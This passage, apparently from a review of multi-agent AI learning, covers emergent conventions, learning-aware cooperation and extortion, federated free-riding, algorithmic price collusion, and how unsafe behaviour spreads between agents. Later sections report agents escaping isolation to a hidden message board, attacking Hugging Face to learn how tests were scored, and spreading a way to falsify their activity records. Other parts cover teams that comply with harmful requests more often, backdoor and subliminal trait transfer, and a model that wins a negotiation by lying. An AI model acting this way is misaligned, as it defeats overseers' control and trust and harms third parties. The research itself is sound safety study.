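Some groups settle quickly, but on an outcome that nobody picked or could have predicted from a single agent. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studied this with groups of 24 language-model agents. In each interaction, two random agents each chose a letter from a list of ten. They gained 100 points if they chose the same letter and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its last five interactions, which is a simple form of experience memory. Its prompt didn't include the fact that it belonged to a group.

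With all four models tested, the whole group came to use one letter. With three of the models, this happened by the fifteenth round. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement, in about the same number of rounds.

Some letters won much more often than others, even where single agents had shown no preference. To find out why, the researchers reduced the choice to Q and M. One of the models, Llama 3.1, chose M 50.8% of the time with an empty memory, which is not significantly different from half. It nearly always repeated its letter after a match and nearly always switched after a mismatch. In the third interaction, an agent that had failed with M and then Q went back to M 85% of the time, while one that had failed with Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. These differences added up until groups strongly favoured M. Testing an agent with an empty memory would not have revealed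 this bias, because it depends on the agent's experience with others.

The researchers also added agents that always used the other letter, to see how many it would take to change an established convention. The share needed ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and the letter the group was using. In an earlier experiment with people, it was about 25%. One faulty hub that never adapts might therefore change the convention in some groups of hubs, while in others the remaining hubs might keep a bad convention even if most of the group always used a different one. The experiment used older models, identical agents and meaningless letters, so its percentages may not apply to hubs on a real street.

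A convention that works in one group can also fail when the group meets another. Hammond and colleagues trained one driving model to give way to emergency vehicles by moving right, as in the United States, and another to move left, as in India. Together, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for two models without this training. Each specialised model was following a sensible local rule, which is what advocates of local learning want agents to learn.

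### Testing agents singly or in pairs

Hammond and colleagues note that developers test AI systems in isolation although the systems will soon interact. In the traffic study, the algorithms that later failed would have passed such a test, because a single learning car did well with every algorithm tried. Testing in pairs isn't enough either, because some of those algorithms failed only with three or more learning cars. In the random games that Sanders and colleagues studied, two players with exactly opposed interests behaved chaotically only in the limit of perfect memory, while larger groups did so over a range of settings.

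Twelve hubs can form 66 pairs, but 4,083 groups of two or more. If each hub has learned something different, testers learn little about one group by testing another, and their results may go out of date as soon as the hubs learn again. Testers can't check every combination, so they need to find out which conditions cause trouble.

Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Microphysics*, propose doing this with controlled simulations. Testers first write down the rules by which agents interact and check whether these are enough to produce the problem. They then change one condition at a time, such as whether agents act together or in turn, what they can see of one another, or how much they remember. If the problem disappears when the agents take turns, the simultaneous updates were probably part of the cause. In the charging example, taking turns removed the swings even though the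 learning speed and the number of cars stayed the same. Developers can choose many of these conditions when they design the system, so they can use the tests to find remedies as well as risks. Pierucci and colleagues add that testers must compare the simulations with evidence from real systems, since a simulation can reproduce a pattern for the wrong reason. That comparison isn't yet possible for a street of learning hubs, because no such street exists.

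## Cooperation, free-riding and collusion between agents with different owners

The electric cars in the charging example all had the same goal of charging at an uncrowded hour. But agents that work for different households or competing firms often have opposing interests, which can lead to conflict or collusion.

### Why selfish learners stop helping each other

Suppose the households at numbers 3 and 8 share a battery. Each evening, either hub can delay its household's washing so that the other household can use the stored power. The household that delays loses 1 point and the other gains 2. The table shows the points each household earns, with number 3 first.

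| | Number 8 delays | Number 8 doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Number 3 delays | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Number 3 doesn't | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs from *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024). Delaying counts as cooperating and refusing as defecting. A hub earns 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

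If number 3 cooperates with probability p and number 8 with probability q, their average payoffs are

V₃ = 2q − p and V₈ = 2p − q

Number 3 controls only p, and V₃ falls by 1 for each unit that p rises, so its gradient always points towards less cooperation. The same is true of number 8. Suppose both start at 0.9, where each earns 0.9, and use a step size of 0.1. After one step both are at 0.8, and each hub has gained 0.1 from its own change and lost 0.2 from the other's. After nine steps neither cooperates and both earn nothing, even though each hub's own change raised its earnings at every step.

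The hubs meet every evening, so each could respond to the other's earlier moves. A hub that plays tit-for-tat cooperates on the first evening and then copies the other's last move. When two such hubs meet, neither gains by defecting if both give enough weight to future rewards. But permanent defection is also an equilibrium, and ordinary learners usually reach it. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, trained pairs of agents on a repeated game in which each agent receives −1 a round for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Over 50 runs, agents that each followed their own gradient averaged −1.98.

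A simplified version of the battery game shows why they don't learn tit-for-tat. Suppose number 3 never cooperates after number 8 has defected, and cooperates with probability r after number 8 has cooperated. If number 8 cooperates on a share q of evenings, the long-run averages are

V₃ = (2 − r)q and V₈ = (2r − 1)q

When r is above one half, number 8 earns more by cooperating more, so number 3 could teach it to cooperate by keeping r high. But number 3's gradient treats q as fixed, so it includes the payoff number 3 loses by returning a favour and leaves out the effect of r on what number 8 learns. With q fixed, V₃ falls as r rises. Number 3 therefore lowers r, and number 8 then has no reason to cooperate.

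### Anticipating what the other will learn

Foerster and colleagues' method, LOLA, puts the missing effect back. A LOLA agent works out the step that the other agent is about to take, and chooses its own step to influence it. For number 3, the update is

θ₃ ← θ₃ + δ [∇₃V₃ + η (∇₈V₃)ᵀ ∇₃∇₈V₈]

where δ and η are step sizes. The first term in the brackets is the ordinary gradient. The second multiplies how much number 8's behaviour matters to number 3 by how far number 3 can redirect number 8's next step. In the simplified battery game these factors are 2 − r and 2, so the slope for r changes from −q to

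−q + 2η(2 − r)

With q = 0.5, r = 0 and η = 0.25, it changes from −0.5 to +0.5, and number 3 starts learning to return favours. If the hubs met only once, LOLA would make no difference, because number 3 could not affect the direction in which number 8 learns.

In Foerster and colleagues' experiments, pairs of LOLA agents earned an average payoff of −1.06, close to that of full cooperation, and their behaviour matched tit-for-tat 81% of the time, compared with 21% for ordinary learners. When a LOLA agent faced an ordinary learner, it earned −1.28 and its opponent earned −1.54. Both earned more than two ordinary learners did against each other, so an owner has a selfish reason to adopt LOLA even if other owners don't.

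However, these agents could read each other's parameters. In a harder game, LOLA agents with this access picked up coins of their own colour, the cooperative choice, about 80% of the time. This fell to about 60% when they had to infer the other's parameters from its behaviour. LOLA also assumes that the other agent is an ordinary learner. *COLA* (2022) points out that this is wrong when two LOLA agents meet, because each treats the other as a learner that does not shape it in return.

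### Extortion

An agent that can teach another to cooperate can also do so on unfair terms. If number 3 sets r to 0.6, number 8 earns 0.2q and number 3 earns 1.4q, seven times as much. Number 8 still learns to cooperate every evening, because 0.2q is better than nothing. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* credits William Press and Freeman Dyson with discovering such extortionate strategies, with which a player never earns less than the opponent.

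Meulemans and colleagues found that agents aware of others' learning extort ordinary learners. When two of these extortionate agents meet, though, each rewards the other for cooperating more, and they learn to cooperate fully. Learning-aware agents escaped mutual defection only in groups that included ordinary learners, because they first discovered how to influence others by practising on the ordinary learners, which were easy to influence.

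On a street, the sophisticated hubs would cooperate with each other and exploit the simpler hubs in other households. The simpler hubs might still gain something. In a game about cleaning a river to make apples grow, learning-aware agents got ordinary learners to do more of the cleaning, but those learners earned more than they did alongside other kinds of agent.

### Experiments with language models

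Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* that ordinary reinforcement learning made language models from several families greedy in all three games tested. Language models learn from human text and often start out cooperative, but this did not prevent the drift to defection.

In one of these games, two agents exchange messages and then divide ten coins. Each coin is worth 10 points to one agent and 1 point to the other. The agents swap roles at random, so both do best in the long run if whoever values the coins more takes them all. The table shows average points per round. Greedy agents learned from their own rewards, and cooperative agents from the sum of both agents' rewards. Reciprocal agents learned with Advantage Alignment, a successor to LOLA.

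| Pair | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy and greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperative and cooperative | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperative and greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Reciprocal and reciprocal | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Reciprocal and greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Advantage Alignment reinforces actions that help the other agent when the learner has recently done well, and discourages them when the learner has done badly. It avoids LOLA's heaviest calculations, which grow with the square of the number of weights. But training requires data on how well each action turned out for the other agent, so number 3's trainer would need number 8's results. The method is also unreliable, as two of the eight training runs ended in greedy behaviour and all three attempts with a model from another family failed.

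Piche and colleagues also trained an adapter for a seven-billion-weight model to play against a frozen model with 120 billion weights. The small model learned to claim that scissors beat rock, which made it appear to value the coins more, and the large model, running with little reasoning, accepted the claim. A frozen model can therefore be exploited by a smaller opponent that keeps learning. When the frozen opponent was a reciprocal agent, the learner found no way to exploit it and learned to cooperate.

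Learning can also make an agent easier to exploit. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) used a model with about two billion weights, smaller than the one that learned on an iPhone. One agent, an ordinary learner, updated its adapter after every 20 rounds. The other, the shaper, updated only after 100 rounds, so it could see how its behaviour changed what its opponent learned, though it never saw its opponent's weights. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners earned 1.00 each per round. Against the shaper, the ordinary learner earned 0.10 and the shaper earned 3.96. The ordinary learner could have earned at least 1 per round by always defecting, so learning left it worse off than that fixed rule would have.

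Shaping can also help both sides. In a game where two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, ordinary pairs usually hunted hares and averaged 1.30, but pairs with a shaper averaged 3.96 each. Garcia Segura and colleagues tested only one small model, and their agents chose between two moves and could not talk.

Agents may not need special algorithms to learn reciprocity. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) used standard reinforcement learning to train small sequence models, which are related to language models. The agents played half their games against other learners and half against opponents with random fixed strategies. They learned to work out what kind of opponent they faced within each 100-round game and adapt to it. This adaptability made them vulnerable to extortion, and when they tried to extort each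 other, they ended up cooperating. Agents that trained only against other learners ended up defecting.

### Taking updates and giving none

Shared learning is a prisoner's dilemma with many players. Suppose that a hub loses 1 point by training and sending an update, and that the update improves the model in each of the twelve houses, including its own, by 0.25 points. If every hub contributes, each gains 12 × 0.25 − 1 = 2. A hub that takes the others' updates and sends nothing gains 11 × 0.25 = 2.75, but if every hub does this, none gains anything. The burden of contributing can be substantial, as the iPhone tests showed. A hub might also share what was easy to learn and withhold what took more effort, such as a fortnight's experience with a heat pump, especially if its manufacturer competes with the makers of the neighbours' hubs.

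In federated averaging, a free rider can appear to take part by returning the server's own model unchanged. If three of twelve equally weighted hubs do this, the shared model moves only three quarters as far in each round. Filters that look for unusual updates may miss this behavior, and secure aggregation hides it completely.

Tit-for-tat might reduce free-riding among neighbours who swap updates directly, but it would also cut off households that have little to offer. From the outside, an agent with no data of its own, like some of those in *GLow*, looks much like a free rider.

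Researchers have therefore proposed paying for contributions. *iDML* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reviews several schemes for federated learning. In one, a server announces a total reward and each device decides how much training to do for it. Others use auctions, or pay according to how much each contribution improves the model. *iDML* objects that these schemes assume all participants act in the same way and can't detect attacks. Paying for improvement can also undervalue shared knowledge. If two households supply the same Welsh recordings, removing either copy doesn't change the model, so neither household would earn anything, even though the model needs one of the copies. Averaging each hub's contribution over every possible group would be fairer, but with twelve hubs there are 4,096 groups to evaluate.

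*iDML* replaces the server with a smart contract, a program that many computers on a blockchain run and check. When a neighbour trains a model for a learner, other devices test the result and vote on whether it helped. Devices that repeatedly contribute nothing useful are penalised and eventually excluded. The training itself stays off the blockchain to keep costs down.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that payment creates a new reason to cheat, because a device may claim the reward for fake or useless work. Validators can catch this only if they have suitable test data, and they may reject honest updates from unusual households. Validators could also collude with cheating devices, and each validator that sees an update adds to the privacy risk. An excluded device may rejoin under a new name.

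### Cooperation at other people's expense

The strategy that lets two hubs share a battery can also let two sellers keep prices high, if each responds to the other's price cut by cutting its own price. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) calls it "autonomous algorithmic collusion" when learning software produces high prices although nobody designed it to collude. This could happen on the street if a few hubs sold solar power to the other households.

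Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two firms that set their prices by Q-learning. In each round, both agents chose one of 15 prices, knowing only the prices from the round before. They had no instructions to collude and couldn't communicate. The researchers measured the result as

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

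so 0 means full competition and 1 means that the firms earn as much as a monopoly would. Across the settings tested, Δ was between 0.7 and 0.9.

High prices alone don't prove collusion, because the agents might have learned badly. But when one agent cut its price, the other punished it by cutting too, and both then gradually returned to the old level. Agents that couldn't remember past prices, and so couldn't punish price cuts, priced almost competitively. Making agents less patient also lowered Δ. In one setting it fell to 0.16, and rounding prices to the nearest allowed value could by itself produce 0.12. The agents were therefore able to compete when collusion would not have been profitable.

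The main objection is that the agents learn too slowly. They typically needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, which would take eight years if prices changed every five minutes. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start rising much earlier, and that firms can train their software in simulations before using it. They tested the second point by pairing trained agents with new partners. Δ fell from 0.85 to about 0.2, so most of what an agent had learned worked only with its old partner. Δ then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because firms could still earn less for up to about ten months while their agents relearned.

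Critics also doubt that the simulation is realistic. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) notes that most of this research covers only two firms, while collusion gets harder with more firms, both in theory and in laboratory experiments. In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, Δ was still 0.56 with four firms, 0.71 when one of two firms had a quarter of the other's costs, and just under 0.6 when a firm kept entering and leaving the market. But they tested these complications one at a time, and always with the same kind of algorithm.

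*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) shows in a pricing model that collusion is harder to sustain if one agent is less patient than the other. Suppose two sellers each earn 1 a round at a high price, and a seller that undercuts the other earns 2 once and nothing afterwards. If a seller values each round's profit at 90% of the previous one's, keeping the price high is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so it doesn't undercut. At 40%, keeping the price high is worth only 1.67, which is less than 2, so the seller undercuts and the agreement collapses. Hubs from different manufacturers may differ in patience, though hubs that share a base model and settings may not.

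### Evidence from German petrol stations

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, and a public database records every station's prices. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) used the database to study how profit margins changed. Nobody publishes which stations use the software, so they classed a station as a likely user if its behaviour changed abruptly in at least two ways within four weeks, for example by changing prices more often and reacting faster to rivals. About a fifth of stations met this test, most of them from the summer of 2017.

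Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect margins. To allow for this, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from how many stations of the same brand had adopted. This works only if a brand's enthusiasm for the software affects a station's margins solely by making that station more likely to adopt it. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) found that adoption raised margins by about 15%. In markets with two or three stations, margins were almost 40% higher where all had adopted than where none had. An earlier version by Assad put these effects at 9% overall and 28% in markets with two stations. The size of the effect therefore depends on the analysis, but both versions found a larger effect in markets with few stations.

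Margins did not rise where only one of two stations adopted the software. This fits collusion well and is hard to explain if the software simply forecasts demand better. In markets where every station adopted, stations also became quicker to match a rival's price cuts, but not its price rises. Clark and Ershov caution that they have no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by any company. They also don't know whether competing stations used the same software, which could have coordinated prices centrally. Even so, the study is the best evidence that algorithmic collusion occurs outside simulations.

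Language models can collude as well. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models with a memory of earlier rounds ran firms and divided up markets for several products without exchanging messages. It also cites work in which sellers and shopping platforms separately learned to exploit the biases of customers' AI shopping assistants. Hubs that buy a household's groceries could be victims of this kind of collusion.

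### Commitments, mediators, reputation and identity

Several mechanisms could help hubs cooperate without relying on how they learn. One is an enforceable commitment. Suppose the hubs at numbers 3 and 8 each put down a deposit and lose 1.5 points of it whenever they refuse to delay the washing. Refusing saves a hub only 1 point, so both cooperate. A smart contract could hold the deposits without a bank, but it can't directly detect when a washing machine runs. It therefore needs a meter that both households trust, and whoever controls that meter decides which hub loses points.

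A hub could instead commit by showing its neighbour the program it will follow. The neighbour would need proof that the hub really runs this program, perhaps from sealed hardware, which would bring in the chip maker as an authority. The proof would also no longer be valid once the hub learned something new. Transparency alone is also not enough. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) found that ordinary learners ended up defecting even when they were transparent to each other.

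A mediator is a service to which either hub can delegate its decision. It cooperates for both hubs if both use it, and defects for a hub that uses it alone. The table shows what number 3 earns.

| Number 3's choice | Number 8 uses the mediator | Number 8 cooperates alone | Number 8 defects alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the mediator | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Cooperate alone | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Defect alone | 0 | 2 | 0 |

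Using the mediator is never worse than the alternatives and sometimes better, so even selfish hubs should choose it. Both hubs must trust the mediator, and it must have enough information to act for them. The mediator becomes a central authority for that one decision, although hubs can decline to use it, and different pairs can choose different mediators.

Reputation needs less central control. Suppose number 3 deals with a different neighbour each evening and returns to the same one after eleven evenings. Number 3 gains 1 point by cheating a neighbour once, then loses 1 point each time they meet again, because that neighbour no longer cooperates. If number 3 values a point each evening at 90% of a point the evening before, these losses add up to only 0.46 points today, so number 3 gains overall by cheating. If the victim warns the whole street and nobody cooperates with number 3 again, the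 losses add up to 9 points and outweigh the gain. Hubs can pass on such warnings without a server, but they need a way to deal with false ones. Warnings can also reveal private details of the dealings they describe.

Reputation, deposits and exclusion all depend on lasting identities, because otherwise a cheat could return under a new one. Somebody has to issue these identities, as UNaIVERSE's root server does for its agents. The hubs on a street could accept certificates from several manufacturers, which would divide control over identities among a few companies but not remove it. A certificate also shows only which hub sent a message, and that hub may behave differently after learning something new.

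Knowing an opponent's identity might hinder cooperation. When Weis and colleagues gave their agents labels during training that described the opponent's type or strategy, the agents no longer had to work this out from behaviour, and they learned to defect. This isn't evidence against certificates that only let hubs recognise each other, but it suggests that designers should test how agents learn when they have information like these labels.

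Sellers could use the same mechanisms to enforce a cartel. A smart contract can punish a price cut as easily as a refusal to share a battery, and the sellers have no reason to stop this because the buyers bear the cost. Pierucci and colleagues report that prompts telling agents not to collude can fail when collusion is profitable, while rules that an outside system enforces as the agents run can reduce collusion. Such a system needs to see the sellers' prices and have the power to penalise them, so a decentralised market would still need a regulator to limit collusion.

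## How unsafe behaviour spreads and compounds between agents

Agents can also cause harm together when their interests don't conflict. A team may carry out a harmful request that each member would usually refuse when working alone. One agent can pick up from another a bad lesson that it would never have learned by itself.

### Unsafe teams of safe agents

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Train Locally, Learn Together*, built two kinds of team from copies of Qwen3-8B, a language model trained to refuse harmful requests. In the first, a chain, a solver drafts an answer, a verifier looks for errors, a corrector fixes them and a decider writes the reply. In the second, three analysers work separately and a synthesiser combines their answers. On StrongReject, a set of harmful requests, the attack success rate was 59.1% for a single copy of the model, 81.7% for the chain and 86.7% for the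 second team.

StrongReject counts an attack as successful if the system complies instead of refusing. On HarmBench, which uses a classifier to judge whether the final answer is harmful, the teams barely differed from the single model. Of 159 requests, 27 succeeded against the single model, 28 against the chain and 31 against the second team. The teams also refused fewer safe requests that only look dangerous (6.8% and 5.6%, compared with 12.8% for the single model). The teams clearly refused less often, but there is little evidence that their answers were more harmful.

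Chen and colleagues explain the difference by what each agent reads. In a chain of three agents, a request q produces the messages

m₁ = g₁(q; θ₁), m₂ = g₂(q, m₁; θ₂), m₃ = g₃(q, m₂; θ₃)

where θ₁ is the first agent's weights and g₁ the way it turns its input into a message. The third agent's loss therefore depends on all three sets of weights, because the first two agents write part of its input. A safety test of the third agent alone shows how it responds to a bare request, whereas in the team it sees a request with a finished draft attached.

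One member without safety training does much more damage, and how much depends on its position. Replacing the solver with a version that no longer refused harmful requests let HarmBench attacks on the chain succeed 42.8% of the time. Replacing any one of the other three members led to a success rate of 19 to 21%. In the second team, replacing the synthesiser did the most damage, with attacks succeeding 52.8% of the time.

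Teams also broke ethical rules more than single agents did on more realistic work, though they met business goals better. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found this in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, using 12 tasks for a simulated consultancy and a software company. Agents given a narrow part of a job dropped rules that applied to the whole job, and well-behaved agents failed to correct the others. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) studies the same settings and suggests that agents need to know the whole system's safety goals and have the authority to act on them. It also warns that a team that behaves well on one task may not do so on another.

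### Safety training without a central trainer

Chen and colleagues' remedy is to train the team together while each agent's records stay on its own device. They use the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), an established way to split one optimisation problem among several computers. Each agent i has its own copy x_i of an adapter, and z is the version on which they are trying to agree. The team first answers a set of harmful and ordinary requests, and a scoring program marks the results. Each agent then trains on its own messages, preferring those from successful runs, with a penalty for moving far from the agreed version:

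x_i ← the x that minimises f_i(x) + (ρ/2) ‖x − z + u_i‖²

Here f_i is the agent's own loss, ρ sets the strength of the penalty, and u_i is a correction that starts at zero. Next, the agents average their results, and each updates its correction:

z ← average of (x_j + u_j) over all agents

u_i ← u_i + x_i − z

The correction adds up an agent's past disagreements with the group. Suppose the hubs at numbers 3 and 8 must agree on one bedroom temperature. Number 3 has a target of 17 degrees and a loss of (x − 17)². Number 8 has a target of 21 and, because of the baby, a steeper loss of 3(x − 21)². The total loss is lowest at 20 degrees. With ρ = 2 and no correction, repeated training and averaging settles at 19.4, because the penalty limits how far the hub with the steeper loss can pull the average. With the correction, z rises from 19 to 19.25, 19.5 and 19.69 in the first three rounds, and eventually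 reaches 20.

The correction made a large difference in the experiments too. The table shows HarmBench attack success rates (%) for teams whose solver or synthesiser had lost its safety training.

| Training | Chain | Analysers and synthesiser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8 | 52.8 |
| Each agent alone | 41.5 | 34.6 |
| Averaging without the correction | 42.1 | 37.1 |
| Full ADMM | 25.2 | 26.4 |
| Central training | 25.8 | 25.2 |

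The best result was a fall of 26.4 percentage points, which halved the rate and nearly matched central training. The agents can also average by gossip, through exchanges with their neighbours. In a test with eight agents in a ring, two exchanges per round brought most of the benefit.

Safety training made the teams more cautious in general, and the second team's refusals of safe requests rose from 8.4% to 13.6%. The method did little for some teams. In a chain of three agents, it lowered the attack success rate by only 3.1 points. When the analysers and synthesiser all had their normal safety training, the method reduced compliance on StrongReject only to 78.9%, far above the single model's 59.1%.

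All the agents shared a base model and an identical frozen part of the adapter, which hubs from different manufacturers would not. The agent without safety training also took part honestly in the repair. A Byzantine device could send false values, which plain averaging does not protect against. Although the records stay local, somebody must still choose the test requests and judge the team's answers.

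### A simple model of contagion

Unsafe behaviour can also spread from one agent to another over time. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, describe this with a model from the study of epidemics. An agent is affected while it follows an unsafe strategy, and recovers when it corrects itself or someone isolates or resets it. In the simplest version, each affected agent affects

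R = d × q

others, where d is the number of agents it passes the strategy to before it recovers, and q is the probability that each of them adopts it.

If each affected agent reaches three others and half of them adopt the strategy, R is 1.5. A single case then leads to 1.5 new cases in the first round, 2.25 in the second and about 58 in the tenth, bringing the total to 171. If each agent reaches only two others and 40% of them adopt the strategy, R is 0.8, and the spread dies out after about five cases, including the first.

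Growth slows as agents run out of unaffected contacts. If agents that recover can relapse, the number affected levels off when each affected agent causes one new case on average. For R = 1.5, this happens when a third of the population is affected. An outbreak can also die out early by chance. If the number of new cases each agent causes follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1.5, 42% of outbreaks that begin with one agent die out. A few incidents that died out are therefore weak evidence that R is below 1.

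How often outbreaks start is separate from R. If a hub invents an unsafe shortcut once in 100,000 tasks, a town with 10,000 hubs that each do ten tasks a day has a 63% chance of at least one such invention on any given day. If hubs invented the shortcut less often, that chance would fall, but R would stay the same.

More links raise R, and a shared message board raises it a lot, because one post can reach everybody. Slow correction also raises it, because an agent that stays affected twice as long reaches about twice as many others. Different kinds of agent may also have different values of q, so an average can mislead. Suppose an affected hub of one make affects 1.2 others of its own make and 0.1 of a second make, while an affected hub of the second make affects 0.1 of each. The first make can then sustain an outbreak by itself, although the average of 0.75 new cases per hub suggests that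 outbreaks die out. R for the whole population is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these four numbers, which is 1.21.

The model assumes that q is the same at every contact, but this may not hold for beliefs. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) found that as an agent's exposure to a claim grows, its probability of adopting the claim follows an S-shaped curve, barely rising at first and then climbing steeply. The claim's plausibility, the reliability of its source and the agent's earlier beliefs shift this curve. Beliefs spread further on clustered networks, in which an agent's neighbours are also linked to one another. This would make a close-knit street more vulnerable than its number of links suggests, because a hub may hear the same false claim from several neighbours who all got it from one source.

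In the same experiments, removing an established belief was harder than preventing it. But giving an agent a simple prior belief could make it anything from very willing to accept what others told it to completely unwilling. Designers can also change what agents see. Pierucci and colleagues, for example, studied herding by separately varying how many likes a news item showed and where it appeared in the agents' shared feed.

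### Spread through messages

Unsafe behaviour spreads most directly when one agent tells another what to do. Wu and colleagues tested how readily language models follow other agents, using 20 simulated administrative and technical tasks. On legitimate versions of the tasks, the four models in the main test took a forbidden action in 0 to 5% of cases. The researchers then gave each model the record of an unfinished job in which a previous agent had been about to take that action, and told it only to continue. The models took the forbidden action in 40 to 95% of these cases.

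The models were more likely to take a harmful action when they took over an unfinished job than when someone asked for the action directly. One model took it 85% of the time after taking over the job and 40% of the time after a direct request. Records cut off partway through had much less effect, and with one model they led to harm only if they contained at least one complete command. An unfinished job may look as if someone has already approved it, so Wu and colleagues recommend that an agent taking over a job check its permission again before changing anything.

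Each model tried each version of a task only once, and a modified model wrote the unsafe records. No agent passed the behaviour on to a third, so the experiment gives a rough idea of q under these conditions but not of R.

Agents can also change more gradually through contact with each other. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) reports that ordinary agents in repeated three-player games drifted towards antisocial behaviour through interaction alone. Repeating their original instructions often made the drift worse. A steering technique reduced it by reinforcing traits the model already had.

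Developers may not know which of their agents can communicate. Wu and colleagues examined 14 set-ups that people use to test agents in parallel. In one, the researchers could pass information between two supposedly separate environments using only the tools that an agent would have. A different network setting blocked this.

### Spread through shared memories and skills

A message affects the agent that reads it now, but a note in a shared experience memory can affect every agent that retrieves it later, even after the agent that wrote it has recovered. This raises d in the model. Wu and colleagues cite a simulation in which an attacker put a harmful image into one agent's memory and it spread to others as the agents interacted in pairs. They also cite attacks that exploit the way agents reuse records of past experience.

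The same thing could happen without an attacker. The customer-service agent described earlier learned from one happy customer to grant refunds too freely. If it had shared that note, other agents could have started with the same bad habit. Skills, which are programs or procedures that one agent writes and others reuse, carry a similar risk because the receiving agent may run them without working out why they are safe.

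### Spread through weights

The backdoor experiment with 16 devices showed that agents that average their weights can pass on behaviour they never learned from their own data. Behaviour can also spread less obviously through subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's traits from training data that seem unrelated to those traits. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 for models with a common origin.

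*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers and train a second copy of the model on the remaining 10,000 examples. This student then names cats as its favourite animal more often than it did before this training. The signal seems to lie in the places where teacher and student would have chosen different digits, because the effect disappears if training ignores those places.

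Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. It was strongest at intermediate adapter ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the student having the same standing instructions in training and in the test. One student named wolves 9% of the time before training. After training, it named them 50% of the time with matching instructions, but only 13% with none. The effect did not appear in Llama 3.1 or for a preference for dolphins.

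Home hubs could easily meet the conditions under which subliminal learning occurs. A hub would train an adapter instead of all its weights, its standing instructions might stay the same for months, and hubs of one make would share a base model. They would also need to train on each other's output, as agents do in PEEPLL. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) adds that the signal is partly shared between related traits, so a student may pick up more than the one trait its teacher had. These are laboratory results, mostly about harmless preferences, but they show that a filter that checks shared training data only for harmful content can miss traits that a model would learn from it.

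### A real incident

Agents have also drawn one another into harmful behaviour outside planned experiments. In July 2026, OpenAI ran security tests on tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 of these agents found a way to communicate on an unauthorised message board, where they sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find out how the tests were scored.

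Once the attack was under way, over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board quickly joined it. They recognised that it was unethical and outside their task, but wanted to help the group cheat on the tests. *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, the report's discussion page on the forum LessWrong, quotes one agent that called the activity malicious and declined to take part. Agents also used the board to spread a technique for falsifying parts of their own activity records, which resembles the spread of skills. About 7% of the agents whose records the investigators studied eventually used the technique, though most of those apparently only tested it.

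The 90% figure applies only to agents that had already found the board, and most agents in the tests never found it. Many of those that did had impossible tasks, so they shared a reason to cheat. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack were copies of one research model, and one researcher suggested that earlier training to collaborate might explain their willingness to help. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the behaviour spread between agents and how much came from similar agents responding alike to the same situation. The investigators also relied on AI agents to read most of the records, and they expect that some errors remain. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI released its own 37-page account on the same day.

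The incident shows that capable agents may join harmful group activity in large numbers without an outside attacker, although these agents belonged to one company and did not learn on separate owners' devices. It also fits the model's prediction that shorter periods of activity limit spread. The attack faded after many agents, including its main coordinators, reached the end of their runs, but a lack of useful results also contributed.

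### Spreading warnings

The same connections can also spread safety lessons. Soltoggio and colleagues point out that agents that share knowledge don't each have to repeat a dangerous experience. If a particular setting makes the heating system at number 5 overheat, the other eleven hubs can learn to avoid that setting without having the same accident.

A warning can also overtake a bad lesson. Suppose a bad lesson spreads with R = 1.5, and someone issues a warning three rounds after it starts. If each warned hub warns three more, the warning reaches nine new hubs in round five, when the bad lesson reaches fewer than eight. Another reason to send warnings early is the finding that established beliefs are hard to dislodge. Cutting links would slow warnings as well as bad lessons, so it may be better to keep the links and make hubs more selective about what they adopt.

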